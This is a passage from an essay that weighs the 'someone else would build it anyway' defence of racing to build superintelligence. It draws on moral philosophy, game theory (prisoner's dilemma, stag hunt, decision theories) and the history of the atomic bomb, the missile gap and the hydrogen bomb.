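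Glover's exception for the obscure scientist doesn't cover a frontier company. He says it could matter a great deal if someone as famous as Bertrand Russell refused to go along with others, and the whole industry watches what a company like OpenAI or Google does. Few AI engineers are like the obscure scientist either, since most could find other well-paid work. Glover also concludes that even when the excuse succeeds, it is sometimes better not to publicise it. Many people would apply it carelessly, and AI companies have been publicising it for years.

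### Killing together

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit discusses cases in which several people do harm together. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference to whether he died. Parfit argues that an act can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The people responsible are the smallest group who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. Here that group includes both shooters but not a bystander.

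The frontier companies are in a similar position if they could prevent superintelligence, at least for some years, by all stopping. None could then excuse itself by pointing to the others, because the others have the same excuse. It is harder to say what a single company should do when it can't control the rest. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, raises this as a problem for duties that belong to groups. A company might believe that all the companies together ought to stop, and also that its own participation makes catastrophe less likely because the others won't stop. The first belief doesn't settle whether it should act on the second.

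Kagan instead looks more closely at the difference each person makes. He imagines a butcher who orders a new crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Out of every 25 customers, 24 have no effect on the order, and the other causes the farm to raise and kill 25 more chickens. No customer knows whether her purchase will trigger the order. Her expected effect is therefore 1/25 × 25, or one chicken, even though her purchase will almost certainly change nothing.

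He rejects the idea of giving everyone an equal share of a joint result. Suppose that five people save 25 lives, but four could have managed it. By equal shares, the fifth person would be credited with five lives, and would be justified in staying to help when she could have gone to save someone else. But her help saved nobody, because the other four could have saved all 25. The same objection applies to the figure of 80,000 expected deaths for each AI worker, which is a share of a joint result and might be far from the difference any one worker makes.

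Even a small difference can matter when the stakes are this high. Suppose that a year's delay would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. An engineer whose work brings superintelligence forward by one hour then adds about 9,000 expected deaths. But about 7,000 people die every hour, and if superintelligence would save them, as Bostrom hopes, that would offset most of the harm. So even an engineer who changes the timing very little still has to ask whether the net effect is good or bad.

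The harder case for Kagan is a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which raises the current too little for the victim to feel. If no single switch can change what the victim feels, flipping one has no chance of doing harm, whereas a purchase has a small chance. Kagan argues that at least one switch must change what the victim feels. Most work on AI doesn't raise this problem, because it affects outcomes that either happen or don't, such as whether a safety test catches a fault before release or whether a company finishes before its rival.

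Unlike George, the butcher's customers are not replaced by someone else when they decline to buy. If the shop sold out every day and people were queuing at the door, someone else would buy any chicken that a customer left, and she would save none by holding back. Kagan's method would still apply then, but she would have to ask how likely it is that nobody will take her place.

### A chain of replacements

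Even when somebody does take the place, the effects don't stop there, because the replacement usually leaves another job.

Suppose that Ana, a gifted engineer, gets an offer from a frontier company, where she would do 10 units of useful work a year. If she declines, the company will hire Bo, who would do 9. Going by these two figures alone, her refusal would reduce the company's output by one unit a year. But Bo would be leaving a rival frontier company, where he also does 9 units, and the rival would replace him with Cleo, who works at a bank and would do 8.

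| | First company | Rival company | Total frontier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana accepts | Ana, 10 | Bo, 9 | 19 |
| Ana declines, and Cleo fills Bo's old job | Bo, 9 | Cleo, 8 | 17 |
| Ana declines, and nobody fills Bo's old job | Bo, 9 | Empty, 0 | 9 |

The industry loses two units when Cleo joins, twice as much as the first comparison suggested. However long the chain is, the loss is the difference between Ana's contribution and that of the person who joins from outside the industry. If nobody suitable joins, the industry loses all 10 units.

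Declining the job can also do harm. Suppose Bo had been doing 9 units of safety research at a charity. If Ana declines, he moves to the frontier company, which gets one unit less work than she would have done, and the charity loses his 9 units. If Ana then takes Bo's old job and does 10 units, the charity ends up with one unit more than it had from Bo. So what Ana does next may matter more than whether she declines.

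Companies have chains of replacements too. If a frontier company closes, its rivals can hire its engineers, buy its chips and win its customers, and may quickly replace most of what it did. A company that pauses in the way Irving proposes keeps all three from its rivals, at least for a time.

### Jobs that harm no one extra

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) gives the most developed defence of taking a harmful job that someone else would otherwise do. MacAskill imagines Sophie, who could work as an engineer for a petrochemical company and give much of her salary to charity. If she declines, someone else will take the job, cause at least as much pollution, and probably donate very little. So nobody is worse off if Sophie takes the job, and the people her donations help are better off. MacAskill compares her to Jim, who saves nineteen villagers by shooting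 one who would have died anyway.

Taking a harmful job can change who is harmed, as when a trader who speculates in wheat hurts different poor people from the ones her replacement would have hurt. MacAskill thinks the job can still be a good choice if the harm is an unintended side effect and she either does less harm than her replacement or does much more good with the money she earns. His real-life examples are Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews, and Friedrich Engels, who worked for a capitalist firm he hated in order to support Marx. He thinks Engels showed more integrity by taking the job than he would have by refusing it.

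MacAskill applies the argument only to which career does the most good for others, and leaves open what a person is obliged to do. He doesn't defend what he calls reprehensible careers, such as hit man, concentration camp guard or child trafficker. He also warns that people who take a job they find repugnant may burn out, or adopt their colleagues' values and keep the money instead of donating it.

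The argument helps justify the work of an AI engineer who gives away most of her salary. An engineer who keeps hers gets little support from it, and would have to show that her work itself makes things better. Schindler is also an awkward comparison for a frontier company, because he deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than another manager would have, while a company that hopes to influence its rivals by staying near the front has to build better models. A safety researcher inside the company is closer to Schindler, provided that her work doesn't mainly help the company go faster.

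### The second assassin

We can't measure harm by comparing what someone did with what would otherwise have happened. Suppose an assassin shoots a politician, and a second assassin on the next roof would have fired one second later. By that measure, the first assassin took only one second of life from his victim, even though he murdered the politician. Each assassin could also excuse himself by pointing out that the other was ready to fire, and the politician would be dead without anyone having done him serious harm.

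Philosophers call this a case of pre-emption, in which one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. Such cases are a serious problem for MacAskill's claim that Sophie harms nobody if her replacement would have polluted at least as much. They also mean that a company whose superintelligence kills everyone can't say it did no harm just because a rival's system would have done the same a few months later.

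Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, argues that a cause need not determine whether the outcome happens. He thinks we have a reason not to do something if it brings a bad outcome closer to happening, provided that the outcome might not have happened. This condition can be met even when someone else is ready to do the same thing, since a second assassin can miss or lose his nerve, and a rival company can run out of money or change its mind.

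Pre-emption shows that the first assassin does harm, but it doesn't show that doing harm first is always wrong. Jim also acts before Pedro can, but unlike the assassin, he saves nineteen people by doing so. Jim's defence depends on those people, and "someone else would have done it" does little to justify either him or the assassin. This counts against the weak version of the developer's argument, which claims only that taking part makes no difference. The strong version can still stand, but only if the developer can show that taking part would save people.

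The newcomer that lowered the total risk from 20% to 19.2% saves few people compared with Jim. It contributes 4.5 points of the remaining risk, and its rivals contribute 14.7. If each percentage point were one of the twenty villagers, Jim would shoot four or five, Pedro would shoot fourteen or fifteen, and roughly one would escape. Most people who think Jim should accept the captain's offer would hesitate to accept this one. The newcomer can reply that it is imposing a risk rather than shooting anybody, and that 0.8 points still represents 64 million expected lives.

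### Arms sales

Governments that sell weapons to brutal regimes have long said that another country would get the contract if they refused. In Glover's example, a defender of British arms sales to South Africa could say that the regime would buy the same weapons elsewhere and that British workers would lose their jobs for nothing. Critics can answer, as with the second assassin, that if a British weapon kills a protester, it is no defence that a French one would have killed him.

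The claim that another seller would step in is also usually incomplete. A buyer usually chooses the supplier with the best weapons or the best price, so a refusal may leave it with weapons that are worse, more expensive or delivered later. Each refusal makes it easier for other governments to refuse. In 1977 the UN Security Council made an arms embargo on South Africa compulsory, which shows that governments can partly negotiate what other sellers will do. But South Africa expanded its own arms industry and bought weapons illegally, so the people who said it would get them anyway were partly right.

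The dispute over arms sales resembles the one over AI, except that a government selling arms doesn't normally expect them to kill its own citizens. It can therefore gain from a sale even if the weapons do terrible harm abroad. AI developers would die in the catastrophe they fear, which gives them a stronger reason than arms sellers to agree on a limit.

### The milder camp guard

A harsher analogy compares an AI developer to a concentration camp guard who takes the job because he will be only 90% as brutal as the man who would otherwise get it.

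The milder guard's case resembles the newcomer's in one respect. Suppose he would beat the prisoners 90 times a month and the other man would beat them 100 times. By taking the job, the milder guard would prevent about 1.1 times as much harm as he does, while the newcomer prevented about 1.2 times as much harm as it did. Every prisoner might be slightly better off with the milder guard, just as everyone on Earth was slightly more likely to survive with the newcomer. Yet few people think he should take the job, which is a problem for anyone who defends the newcomer only by saying that everybody's chances improve a little.

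But a camp exists to imprison and kill people, and the guard's beatings are deliberate and certain. AI companies are trying to make something useful, and they may never hurt anyone on this scale. If superintelligence kills everyone, it will probably be an accident. We might also judge the guard differently if the prisoners had begged him to take the job, as the villagers begged Jim.

In another respect, the analogy understates the case against the developer. The guard fills an existing post and doesn't make the camp larger, whereas a new frontier company adds a competitor and may make the others hurry.

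### Alexander's analogies and Pace's

Scott Alexander offered four gentler analogies in a reply to Vitalik Buterin that Pace quotes. Alexander supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, although he thinks both main American parties lie constantly. He hates war, but he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender. He would like a world without nuclear weapons, but he doesn't want any country to give up its own while its enemies keep theirs. He also hates Twitter, but he stays because he thinks bad people would dominate it if the good ones left.

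In all four analogies, as in the developer's situation, the contest goes on after one side leaves. Someone will win on election day whatever the Democrats do, but an AI race has no fixed date, and each competitor may bring its end closer. Ukraine is fighting the army that invaded it, whereas an AI company endangers billions of people who haven't attacked anyone. The Twitter analogy fits a person deciding whether to use a chatbot better than it fits the company that makes one.

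Nuclear weapons are the closest of the four. Glover makes a similar point about a country that disarms alone because it thinks every country should, and is then destroyed. But a nuclear weapon can sit in a silo for decades and deter enemies without being fired. A superintelligence could kill people, including those who built it for protection, without anyone deciding that it should.

Pace answers with four analogies of his own. In the first, Mexican drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens raises a militia to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks what the government should do about the militia if the government stops the cartels itself. The obvious answer is to arrest the militia's members too. This is a good analogy for a government that can stop every company, since having a worse rival doesn't give a careful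 company the right to take over. But Alexander also wants everyone to stop if possible. He and his critics disagree about what to do if nobody can stop the other companies. In the analogy, if the government were about to fall, joining the militia would look much less foolish, although citizens would have good reason to doubt that the militia would give up power afterwards.

The second analogy imagines a world in which firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would kill everyone. Badistan is building enough of them to blackmail Goodistan, and Thirdistan races to do the same first, so that it can seize power and then disarm Badistan. Thirdistan's good intentions don't make its weapons any less deadly. The analogy fits Yudkowsky and Soares's view that superintelligence would kill everyone whoever built it. It doesn't fit the careful developers' claim that they can make superintelligence less likely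 to kill people.

In the third, a new social media platform is so addictive that its users are dying. Some people build a rival platform that is just as deadly, and plan to fix it once everyone has joined. This captures what is alarming about Plan C, in which the safety-minded companies build a dangerous system first and make it safe afterwards. But under Plan C the companies are supposed to make the system safe before they release it, while the rival platform has to keep killing its users until everyone has joined and it can be fixed.

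In the last analogy, an AI safety company starts to build a doomsday device because a competitor is building one. The company's staff are more upstanding than the competitor's and slightly smarter about safety, and an employee wonders whether to stay. Of the four analogies, this is the closest to the choice facing someone who joined a company for its safety work. But calling the product a doomsday device nearly settles the answer, because a doomsday device has no good use and making one slightly safer seems absurd. Suppose instead that the competitor's machine had a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of curing most diseases, and that the safety company could build one with a 5% chance of killing everyone. Staying might still be wrong, but it would no longer be obviously wrong.

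## Whether to act on the rule one wants all developers to follow

The competitor in Pace's last analogy can use the same defense as the safety company. Each can say, perhaps correctly, that if it stopped, the other would still build a doomsday device, but if both continue for that reason, they will build two.

This does not yet refute the excuse, because the same excuse can be true for every developer. When people in the front rows of a stadium stand up, everyone behind them has to stand too. They would all see just as well if they all sat down, but any one spectator who sat down alone would see nothing. To refute the excuse, a critic needs a further argument, such as a moral principle against acting on rules that we couldn't want everyone to follow, or a demonstration that one developer's choice affects, or at least indicates, what the others will choose.

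### Kant's universal-law test

In the *Groundwork*, Kant told people to act only on a maxim that they could at the same time will to be a universal law. A maxim is the principle someone acts on, including the purpose of the act. Borrowing money on a false promise to repay it fails this test, because if everyone short of money did the same, nobody would believe such promises and the borrower wouldn't get his loan. A maxim of never helping strangers fails for a different reason. Everyone could follow it, but a person who will sometimes need help can't reasonably want them to.

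Suppose a developer's maxim is "I will build superintelligence if others would build it anyway." This maxim would still work if everyone acted on it, unlike a maxim of making false promises, which no one would believe if everyone made them. The more companies act on the developer's maxim, the more certain it becomes that others will build. Whether a developer could want everyone to act on it depends on how dangerous it thinks the resulting race would be. Someone who shares Carlsmith's double-digit estimate of the percentage chance of extinction could hardly want that, but someone who thinks the risk is tiny and that competition brings cures sooner might welcome it.

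The developer could also make its maxim more specific, such as "I will build superintelligence carefully if I have tried to get everyone to stop and someone careless would otherwise build it first." If everyone followed this, nobody would be careless, so nobody would have a reason to build. But the maxim passes Kant's test only because we have assumed that everyone applies it correctly. In practice, four companies could each sincerely decide that the other three were careless. This illustrates Elizabeth Anscombe's complaint in "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958) that Kant's test is useless without some rule about which description of an act to use.

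### Alexander's revised rule

In *What Deontological Bars?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander tried to repair the test. A "deontological bar" is another name for a moral constraint. Alexander saw that each side of the AI safety movement was nervous that the other was breaking one. Some campaigners for a pause thought it might be wrong to support any AI company, even the least dangerous. Some people who work with the companies thought mass campaigning might be wrong, because it could mean allying with Steve Bannon, chanting vapid slogans and attracting a few violent followers.

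Alexander starts with the example of assassinating an elected leader, which seems wrong even if the leader's policies will kill thousands of people. One reason is that the assassin may be mistaken about what will happen next. But Alexander thinks that even an assassin who is right should hold back, because far more people believe they are brilliant forecasters than really are. The only stable arrangement is for everyone who believes this about themselves to refuse to act on their forecasts, including the few who could have been trusted.

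The universal-law test gives the right answer about assassination, but Alexander thinks it fails for disarmament. If every country abolished its military, there would be no more wars and governments could spend the money on something better. The test therefore seems to require Ukraine to disband its army, which would be a disaster if Ukraine did it alone. A Kantian can reply that Ukraine's maxim is to keep an army while others threaten it, a maxim every country could follow. But the developer made the same move when it added conditions to its maxim.

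Alexander's first fix is "Don't be the first person to defect from a generally functioning norm". Under this rule, Ukraine may keep its army because other countries have armies, but if no country had one or planned to, it would be wrong to build the first. He recognizes that people who are eager to break a norm will look for signs that it has stopped functioning. For example, he doesn't think the attempts to assassinate President Trump, or a successful one, would justify revenge killings, but he is sure some paranoid person would think so.

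This version also allows too much. Alexander wonders whether he may use his blog to exaggerate the merits of a very effective charity. Mild misinformation is so common online that no functioning norm forbids it, but he still thinks he shouldn't spread it. His final version forbids anything that would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm against it has broken down so that the person would be cooperating while an enemy defected. This exception covers Ukraine but not a blogger, because other bloggers' exaggerations aren't aimed at him and don't doom him to lose. Alexander thinks he would still have to be honest if it lost him 10% of his subscriptions, but he doesn't know what percentage, if any, would change that.

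He thinks the norm against supporting an AI company is thoroughly broken, since there are now many such companies, with tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. He also can't find another group that is refraining from supporting the least responsible companies and would be betrayed by people supporting the most responsible ones. He concludes that neither supporters of a careful developer nor the campaigners are violating a prohibition. But he admits that the same reasoning would allow someone to become a camp guard if they would be slightly less brutal than whoever would otherwise take the job. He thinks that to refuse that job, people would have to act as if everyone would follow their rule while knowing that it isn't true, and he can't see how to handle disarmament if people reason that way.

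He may be conceding too much. Under his final version of the rule, the guard has to show that an enemy would beat him if he refused, as well as that other men take such jobs. The man who takes the job instead hasn't beaten him at anything. A careful developer that stops does lose to its rival, which may then endanger the developer's own staff along with everyone else. So the final rule might allow the developer to build but forbid the guard to take the job. But the guard could say he was acting for the prisoners, who do lose if he refuses. A developer that claims to be protecting the world, rather than its own position, extends the rule in the same way.

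The rule also makes building easier to excuse as more companies do it. The first company to race has no excuse, but the tenth can point to the other nine, even though it is helping to keep the norm broken. A broken norm can't recover if everyone waits for others to follow it, so someone has to go first and accept the disadvantage. Alexander ends by mentioning the "Early Christian Strategy" of doing the right thing in every case, even if that means disarming alone.

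### "We are the good guys"

In his reply to "Against SURA", Vitalik Buterin argues that Alexander has abandoned the morality Alexander defended in the 2010s. Buterin traces this morality to the Golden Rule and Kant, and describes it as treating other people in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. In one of the old posts that Buterin admires, Alexander called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, and violence a symmetric weapon because it works equally well for good and bad people.

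Buterin says that Plan C is not a beautiful weapon. As he sees it, the plan's reasoning is that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it before the bad guys can. Anyone can reason this way, including the people the speaker considers the bad guys. Buterin suggests that in the average conflict, both sides may have equally good grounds for thinking they are right. If so, someone who tries too hard to impose their own idea of justice on the other side starts to look just like a selfish person.

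This is close to Alexander's own argument about assassins. More companies believe they are the careful one than can be right, so perhaps even the company that really is the most careful should hold back. But there is an important difference, because a functioning government remains if all the would-be assassins hold back, whereas if only the scrupulous companies do, the others will continue the race.

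EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) also reports Buterin's warning that Plan C could cause mistrust among the safety-focused companies. That would be a serious problem because, under the plan, those companies are supposed to agree among themselves to pause just as AI becomes really dangerous. Each would have to believe that the others' intentions were as good as its own, even though they would then have the most to gain from breaking the agreement.

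In the part of his answer that Pace quotes, Alexander accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree. But he says he never suggested that people who have tried their hardest to strike a bargain and failed should press the side they think is better to surrender. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Alexander would rather race than bargain. It is a weaker answer to Buterin, because every side can say that it tried its hardest and that it is the better one. A company that publicly promised to stop when the others do would give some evidence of having tried, but so far the companies have expressed support in vaguer terms.

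In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 462*, Alexander also supports a Californian proposal to cap the speed of automated research and development, which he says Anthropic "sort of kind of endorsed in principle". A cap would apply to careful and careless companies alike, so no one would have to identify the good guys. California's governor has so far listed it only as a vague possibility.

### Two games

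Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Suppose Ash and Birch are the only developers, and each must either stop or build without knowing what the other will do. The table gives invented scores for how good each result is by Ash's standards, including any concern it has for everyone else. Birch's scores are the same with the names swapped.

| Ash | Birch | Ash's score in a prisoner's dilemma | Ash's score in a stag hunt |
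|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stops | 3 | 4 |
| Builds | Builds | 1 | 2 |
| Builds | Stops | 4 | 3 |
| Stops | Builds | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, whatever Birch does, Ash does better by building. If Birch stops, Ash gets 4 by building instead of 3, and if Birch builds, Ash gets 1 instead of 0. Birch reasons the same way, so both build and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had stopped.

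The stag hunt takes its name from a story of Rousseau's about hunters who can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, while any of them can run off and catch a hare alone. Here Ash wants to do whatever Birch does. If *p* is the probability that Birch stops, Ash can expect 4*p* by stopping and

3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

by building. Stopping is better if *p* is above 2/3. This is harder to reach with more companies. If Ash has five rivals, any one of which can spoil the result by building, and each decides independently, each must be more than 92% likely to stop. On the other hand, a pause that ends if nobody follows makes it less costly to be the only one who stops. If that raises the score for stopping alone from 0 to 1, then with Birch as the only rival *p* has to be above only 1/2.

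Which game a company is in depends on whether it would still build if it were certain that nobody else would. A company that agreed with Carlsmith about what could justify building would stop if the others did, so it would be in a stag hunt. A company that thinks the risk is small and the prize for coming first is enormous would build anyway, which puts it in a prisoner's dilemma.

Alexander describes cooperating while an enemy defects in the language of the prisoner's dilemma. But since his first choice is for everyone to pause, he seems to think careful companies are in a stag hunt with rivals who probably won't stop. People who want one company to pause first are more hopeful that its rivals will stop too. If Krueger is right that developers are scared but don't believe anything can defuse the race, they may be stuck in a stag hunt in which each builds because it expects the others to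 build.

Yudkowsky and Soares think neither game describes the situation. If any superintelligence would kill everyone, every outcome scores 0 except the one where both companies stop. Ash then loses nothing by stopping, and gains if Birch stops too.

The companies may also have different scores. Suppose Ash has the stag-hunt scores and Birch has the prisoner's-dilemma scores. Birch will build whether or not Ash does, so Ash gets 2 by building and 0 by stopping. One determined rival is therefore enough to keep a reluctant company in the race, if that rival could win it.

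Ash can't find out which game Birch is in by asking. A company that intended to build alone would also want its rivals to believe that it would stop if they did. Birch's actions are better evidence, especially if Birch gives up a lot by taking them. Zvi mentions in *AI #197* that OpenAI now allows at least some form of embedded evaluators, which Anthropic had committed to first. But a company gives up much less by letting in evaluators than by stopping, and one in a prisoner's dilemma might let them in to improve its reputation.

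### Choosing for everyone who reasons alike

So far, Ash has treated Birch's choice as having nothing to do with its own. But the two companies might think so alike that they usually end up making the same decision. Let *m* be the probability that Birch's choice matches Ash's. In the prisoner's dilemma, Ash can then expect 3*m* by stopping and

1*m* + 4(1 − *m*) = 4 − 3*m*

by building, so stopping is better if *m* is above 2/3. At 90%, stopping is worth 2.7 and building only 1.3. The threshold happens to be the same as in the stag hunt, but it means something different. A Birch that was certain to stop whatever Ash did would give Ash a reason to build in the prisoner's dilemma and a reason to stop in the stag hunt.

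Philosophers disagree about whether a match between Ash's and Birch's choices should count in Ash's decision if Ash doesn't cause the match. In causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its act would cause. Ash's decision doesn't affect Birch's, so Ash builds. In evidential decision theory, an agent also considers what its act would be evidence of, and if Ash stops, that is evidence that Birch is stopping too. In functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in 2017, an agent chooses as if it were setting the result of its reasoning wherever that reasoning occurs. If Birch had an exact copy of Ash's decision process, Ash should stop under both evidential and functional decision theory.

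These theories don't always recommend sacrifice. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes 1,000 identical agents who can each pay $1 to volunteer. If at least one agent volunteers, each non-volunteer gets $1 million, but volunteers get nothing. Because the agents all decide in the same way, either they all volunteer and lose $1 each, or none volunteers and they all get nothing. So none of them should volunteer, even though a single volunteer would get the other 999 agents $1 million each.

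The problem changes when each agent knows its own serial number. A good plan is then for agent 1 to volunteer and the rest to hold back. Before learning their numbers, the agents could each expect about $999,000 from this plan. loops thinks that causal and evidential agents would still refuse to volunteer. A functional agent that picks the best overall plan before looking at its number might volunteer, but a plan that has agent 2 volunteer instead is just as good, so the agents also need a way to choose between the plans.

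AI developers differ, so the best rule for all of them might assign them different roles. For example, it could require the leader to stop first, or let only the most careful company build. Some defenders of "better us than them" would like the second rule, but nothing clearly marks one company as the most careful. If every company claims that role, the rule produces a race instead of a single careful builder.

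The critic can therefore make better use of the fact that every developer can offer the same excuse. It is some evidence that the developers reason alike, though it doesn't make the excuse false. When Ash concludes that it should build because it is more careful than Birch, it should expect Birch to be drawing the same conclusion about Ash. If they reach their decisions by the same reasoning, then under functional decision theory Ash should consider what happens when both of them build.

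Carlsmith doesn't think this argument requires Anthropic to shut down alone. He grants that the race may be like a prisoner's dilemma that everyone should coordinate to avoid, and that Anthropic should perhaps therefore follow the policy it wants all participants to follow. But some current and potential participants appear to plan to press ahead regardless of what anyone else does. Their decisions aren't suitably correlated with Anthropic's, so Anthropic can't choose for them.

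One way out he considers is to follow the policy that these actors would adopt if they had better views and intentions. He finds this less natural, at least as a first approach. It is closer to Kant, who was interested in what people could rationally will rather than in predicting what they will do. But a company that stops for this reason has to accept that its actual rivals may ignore the rule it is following.

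Carlsmith's objection doesn't cover companies that would stop if the others did. Suppose Ash has three rivals. Two of them reason as Ash does, and the third will race whatever happens. Ash and those two are then choosing as a group. If all three quit permanently, the third rival builds superintelligence alone. But if they have a ten-month lead, they could pause together for several months and still be ahead. This resembles Alexander's second choice, a pause among the safety-minded companies, and it doesn't require the third rival to cooperate.

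Ash may not need an unusual decision theory if Birch can see what Ash does and respond. In the prisoner's dilemma, stopping is worth it for Ash if it raises Birch's chance of stopping by more than about 33 percentage points. For example, if Birch has a 10% chance of stopping when Ash builds, that chance must be above about 43% when Ash stops. The arithmetic is the same whether Birch is impressed by Ash's example, afraid of its own staff or expecting a new law. A rival that will build whatever Ash does has a 0% chance of stopping, and persuasion won't change that, although a law still might.

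Companies can also influence one another by making agreements. In November 2026, Zvi gave the advice "Honor deals" in a newsletter section headed "Burning Down the Commons Is Also Bad Decision Theory". That advice matters most in a prisoner's dilemma, because each company would gain by breaking an agreement to stop. If Ash always keeps its word, it will sometimes get 3 when it could have got 4. But if everyone knows that Ash breaks agreements whenever it would gain by doing so, nobody will make one with it, and it will get 1.

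Companies' records on softer commitments therefore affect whether a deal to stop is possible. Carlsmith mentions some evidence that Anthropic's early investors got the impression that it was committed to not pushing the frontier, which would conflict with what it does now. He says that if Anthropic made and broke such a commitment, this would be bad and would be a reason to doubt that it would keep others. He also thinks its reluctance was genuine, because it made sacrifices to avoid pushing the frontier, and that giving up a sincere reluctance is different from breaking a promise. That may be fair to Anthropic, but a rival deciding whether to stop needs to know what Anthropic will do next and can't rely much on a sincere reluctance that gives way under competition.

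## Whether others would in fact build it, and how soon

Predicting that a rival will give in to competitive pressure is different from predicting that it would build superintelligence even if no one else were trying to. A company that says others will build it anyway is making a prediction. People have made the same kind of prediction about weapons, and some of them were badly wrong.

### Ever, soon, or whatever we do

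"Others will build it anyway" can mean that someone will build superintelligence eventually, or that if this developer stops, someone else will build it about as soon as this developer would have. It can also mean that someone will build it whatever this developer does, even if the developer bargains with its rivals, warns the public and lobbies for a ban.

The claim that others will build superintelligence is most plausible if it means that someone will do so eventually. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They also expect better algorithms to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run,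 which would make a ban hard to enforce forever. But this is a poor defence for building it now, because the fact that something will happen eventually doesn't excuse harming people by causing it sooner.

Suppose that superintelligence would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone if someone built it today, and that safety research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year. If one developer stops and someone else builds it in 20 years, the risk falls to about 2.4%. If someone else builds it in six months, the risk only falls to about 19%. (Bostrom would also count the people who die of other causes in the meantime.) Even a six-month delay would save about 80 million lives in expectation, so the difference is negligible only if someone else would build it very soon after the first developer would have.

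The moral argument therefore needs at least the claim about timing. That claim is enough for a company whose only alternative is to drop out quietly. A company that could also change what its rivals do, like nearly every state, needs the stronger claim that its rivals would build superintelligence whatever it did.

### The German bomb

In August 1939, Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to urge President Roosevelt to support work on an atomic bomb. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and there seemed no reason Germany should fall behind. Many of the physicists who later joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, were Jewish refugees who dreaded what Hitler would do with one. In its most expensive year, the project cost 0.4% of American GDP.

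Germany decided against an atomic bomb programme in June 1942. Its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, which was too long to affect the war, and the armaments industry needed the materials and workers for other things. The physicist Werner Heisenberg also couldn't rule out that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. Six months later the Americans produced their first chain reaction, in Chicago, and they spent the next two years racing to build a bomb before Germany, which had already stopped trying.

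Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year, it became evident that the Germans had abandoned their bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos, where scientists were designing the weapon, then produced a thick dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat showed that much of this was invented. The officer admitted that the dossier was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so Rotblat said he was worried about his wife in Poland and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

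According to Holdren in *Retrospective*, Rotblat was the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Over the years he asked others why they had stayed, and most often they said they were curious whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought the scientists in these three groups had a social conscience, and that most of the others were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

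The scientists weren't foolish to join the atomic bomb project. Given what they knew in 1939, even a small chance that Hitler alone would have a bomb was a good reason to build one first. It is harder to defend how few of them stopped after learning that Germany was not close to having one. If a developer's good faith depends on whether it would stop once its reason for building no longer held, Rotblat showed good faith and almost nobody else did, although those who wanted to end the war with Japan at least had a new reason to continue.

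The Manhattan Project also helped create the next arms race. Soviet spies took enough information from it for the Soviet Union to test its own bomb in 1949. Without the fear of Hitler, the United States might not have spent so much on the bomb, and nuclear weapons might have arrived years later, perhaps after Stalin's death.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, American officials became convinced that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than they did. The Soviets had tested one in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. Secret estimates put the Soviet force at several hundred missiles by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most of the American bomber fleet before it could take off. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was then a young analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked for the air force. He worked seventy-hour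 weeks on the problem, and he didn't join RAND's generous retirement plan because he didn't expect to live long enough to collect.

In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four, while the United States had about forty. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been bluffing when he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He could have built many more but had chosen not to, which made Ellsberg doubt that the Soviets had ever been planning the surprise attack he was working to prevent. Few people could learn that the earlier estimates were wrong, because officials classified the new one above top secret.

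Soviet officials made a similar mistake. President Nixon had already shut down the American biological weapons programme when the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty against such weapons in 1972. The Soviets assumed that the Americans would cheat, and they went on to run the largest biological weapons programme in history.

*Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, by Haydn Belfield and a co-author, draws on this history to argue that officials should examine such claims calmly before arming in response. For AI, that would mean looking for signs of a sprint, such as leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing, large purchases of chips or a jump in government spending. The advice is sound, but a collection of mistaken races can't show how often such claims are mistaken. Intelligence agencies also underestimate rivals. American officials, for example,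 had expected the Soviets to take much longer to build their first atomic bomb.

### The hydrogen bomb

The United States did have a close rival in developing the hydrogen bomb. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American officials argued about whether to develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. A committee of scientists chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer opposed it, and thought the United States could safely hold back even if the Soviets secretly developed it. Supporters said the Soviets might already be ahead. President Truman sided with the supporters on January 31, 1950.

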